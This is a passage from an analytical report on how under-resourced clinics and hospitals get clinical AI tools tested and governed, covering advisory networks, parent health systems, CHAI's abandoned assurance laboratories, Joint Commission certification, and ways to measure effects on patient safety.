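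A clinic may not have five such people. Fierce Healthcare's *'I wish we could be more optimistic'* described North Country Healthcare, which runs 13 rural clinics in northern Arizona and joined the network to try an AI scribe. The clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost daily. Their record system was about to lose support, and replacing it would take about a year. North Country's chief information officer and compliance director both left after the programme began. Jennifer Cortes, the doctor who led the project, said she was "super grateful" for the network's help reviewing documents, but the advisers could not supply the missing staff or money.

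Community-University Health Care Center's *Beyond the Hype* describes how the Minneapolis team also had to change its plans, setting up AI governance when a predictive tool was delayed. That may have been the better order, since the clinic now has a process for judging the tool before anyone relies on it.

The programme's main limit is its scale. Gulamali and colleagues count 1,500 community health centres and 6,200 hospitals in the United States, though many of the hospitals need no such help. At five organisations a year, the programme would take more than 150 years to reach even a tenth of the combined total. Gulamali and colleagues therefore want federal and state governments to fund regional hubs before they require local testing, arguing that a requirement without support would force poorer providers to give up AI. Giving up a tool is sometimes the right result, however. A hospital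 that cannot test a sepsis tool might be safer without it, though a clinic may do little harm by using a scheduling tool it cannot test.

The people who proposed public funding for hubs also have an interest in it. They include employees of DLA Piper, which could be paid to advise clinics, and of Epic, the leading vendor of hospital record systems. Duke now licenses Scout, an AI system that searches and summarises patient records, to other health systems, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026). There is no sign that the partnership steered its five sites towards Duke's products, and Scout came later. But a hub that sells software should not help a clinic choose between the hub's product and a competitor's.

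### Testing by a parent system

A hospital in a larger system can have the testing done for it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built a tool that warns when adult patients are deteriorating, and introduced it at Duke University Hospital in June 2025 and Duke Raleigh Hospital in January 2026. When the institute published its report, a third hospital, Duke Regional, was still validating the tool, and the institute was adapting the workflow to each site.

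Duke's central team already knows the model, so only the local work remains at each new hospital. The tool sends about 12 alerts a day at the university hospital and two in Raleigh. These counts show that the tool is running, but they don't measure how many alerts were correct or whether staff acted on them in time.

The parent pays for this work and can presumably order any of its hospitals to stop using a tool, so it has far more authority than an outside adviser. But it also chose or built the tool, so its team is judging its own work. A doctor in Raleigh who thinks the alerts are poor has to persuade the people who designed them. The arrangement would be stronger if the smaller hospital could suspend the tool on its own authority and report the reason afterwards.

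Independent clinics can get some of the same benefits through an association. The Iowa Primary Care Association provides training, technical help and shared services to 14 community health centres, according to CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026). If the 14 centres shared one full-time analyst, that person could test the same AI scribe at each of them. Each centre would get about 129 hours of the analyst's time a year, as would each client of a compliance chief who serves 14 investment advisers. The analyst should get more done in those hours, because the centres do similar work and may use the same tools.

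### The dispute over assurance laboratories

In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and start-ups, called for a national network of "assurance laboratories" to do much of the testing of AI products before hospitals used them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, had in mind about 30 laboratories, covering regions with different populations.

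Shared testing was attractive because a few experts could serve thousands of hospitals. If a thorough test takes 200 hours and 500 hospitals want the same product, testing it once instead of 500 times saves almost 100,000 hours. A start-up could also show every customer the same independent result. Officials in the Biden administration supported the idea partly because the FDA lacked the staff and money to do the work. Having outside experts do it instead would have been a form of regulatory reliance.

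Critics of shared AI oversight objected to who would run it. Duke, the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins were among the health systems that pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google were also involved. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in health start-ups, argued that these large organisations would gain control over which AI products reached the market. In June 2024 Republican members of Congress warned the FDA against outsourcing its role to groups whose governance did not include small businesses. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, later said that nobody should feel compelled to submit work "for the analysis of their competitors", according to Gizmodo.

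This objection applies even if everyone at the laboratories is honest. A university hospital that sells its own sepsis tool would learn the weaknesses of a rival's tool by testing it. It might also sincerely favour a standard that its own tool happens to meet, such as one requiring very large test datasets that a start-up cannot afford. The network never opened, so there is no evidence on whether this would have happened. CHAI could have reduced the risk by barring laboratories from testing products that compete with their own, publishing the test methods and having a second laboratory repeat a sample of tests.

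In May 2025 CHAI announced a smaller project, a partnership with the company BeeKeeper AI, which tests vendors' heart-failure algorithms on patient data from two medical schools. The algorithms run in a secure environment, and patients' identities are removed from the data. A neutral operator like this could spare vendors from handing their code to a competitor, but someone still has to choose the data and the passing score.

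O'Neill and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, attacked CHAI in an October 2025 Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI the power to regulate start-ups, and that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. In fact, CHAI never had regulatory power, though start-ups may have felt they had to join it.

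By then CHAI had dropped the plan. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that it collapsed in early 2025, near the start of President Trump's second term, after conversations with hospitals. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI concluded that hospitals wanted help monitoring AI tools after installation more than help testing them before purchase. The plan also had practical gaps. When about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss it in October 2024, they were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results.

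CHAI turned instead to promoting companies that sell software for managing and monitoring AI. It certified them at first, but in February 2026 one company said CHAI had asked them to stop calling themselves certified. The American Heart Association is developing a smaller laboratory with Dandelion Health that will cover only predictive tools for heart and related diseases.

Even a neutral laboratory would have left small hospitals with much of the work. It could have confirmed the teaching hospital's results in the example above and perhaps rejected some bad products, but it would not have found that one hospital's blood tests arrive late.

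### A certificate for the hospital

In June 2025 CHAI partnered with the Joint Commission (2025), which accredits hospitals. That September they published guidance covering AI policies, local validation and monitoring, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. In 2026 CHAI released detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in responsible AI use.

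The Joint Commission's AI certification covers a hospital's governance and does not validate individual tools (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). A certified hospital should therefore have a process for checking its sepsis tool, but the certificate does not show that the tool works there. The hospital still has to test the tool and decide when to stop using it. The Joint Commission could presumably withdraw a certificate, but that would not turn the tool off.

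Critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly remote and have about 25 beds or fewer, can also apply for the certificate, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. But the first organisation to earn it, in July 2026, was Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey network. A small hospital can use the playbooks to learn what to check but may have nobody to do it. If large customers or insurers begin to expect the certificate, such a hospital might also feel pressure to write the policies before doing the testing.

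### Did patients become safer?

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who tests locally | Who can stop a tool | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health AI Partnership | Philanthropy for the advice | The site's team, with advice | The site | Sites describe better governance and delayed projects |
| Larger system | The parent | A central team with local staff | The parent, and perhaps the hospital | Members report more testing than independent hospitals |
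| Joint Commission certificate | Presumably the hospital | The hospital | The hospital | First certificate awarded in July 2026 |

None of these results measures harm to patients. The favourable comments from Arizona and Minneapolis are good evidence that the Health AI Partnership's help was useful to the people who received it. But those sites had competed for their places, so they were probably keener than most. In October 2025 Gulamali and colleagues wrote that an independent evaluation was under way but had no findings to share. The partnership has since completed its first full cycle, but there still appear to be no published figures on patient safety.

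Supporters of the hub model also point to an earlier programme that helped small practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had at least partly adopted them, compared with 58% of others. Participants may have been more interested in electronic records to begin with. Adoption is also a poor measure of success for a tool that can do harm, and Gulamali and colleagues themselves say that evaluations of AI support should measure safe and effective use instead.

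Deaths would be the most convincing measure but the hardest to use. If 20% of sepsis patients die and better oversight would reduce that to 18%, a trial would need about 6,000 sepsis patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each small hospital treats 20 cases a year, the trial would need a year's patients from 600 hospitals, half of them with better oversight.

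Counting missed cases would be more practical. If outside help led the small hospital to fix its late blood tests, the tool might miss four cases in 20 instead of ten. A trial with a few dozen hospitals could detect a change of that size. Funders could choose at random which applicants get help first and use the others as a comparison group for a year. Most applicants would have to wait anyway, because there are places for only five organisations at a time.
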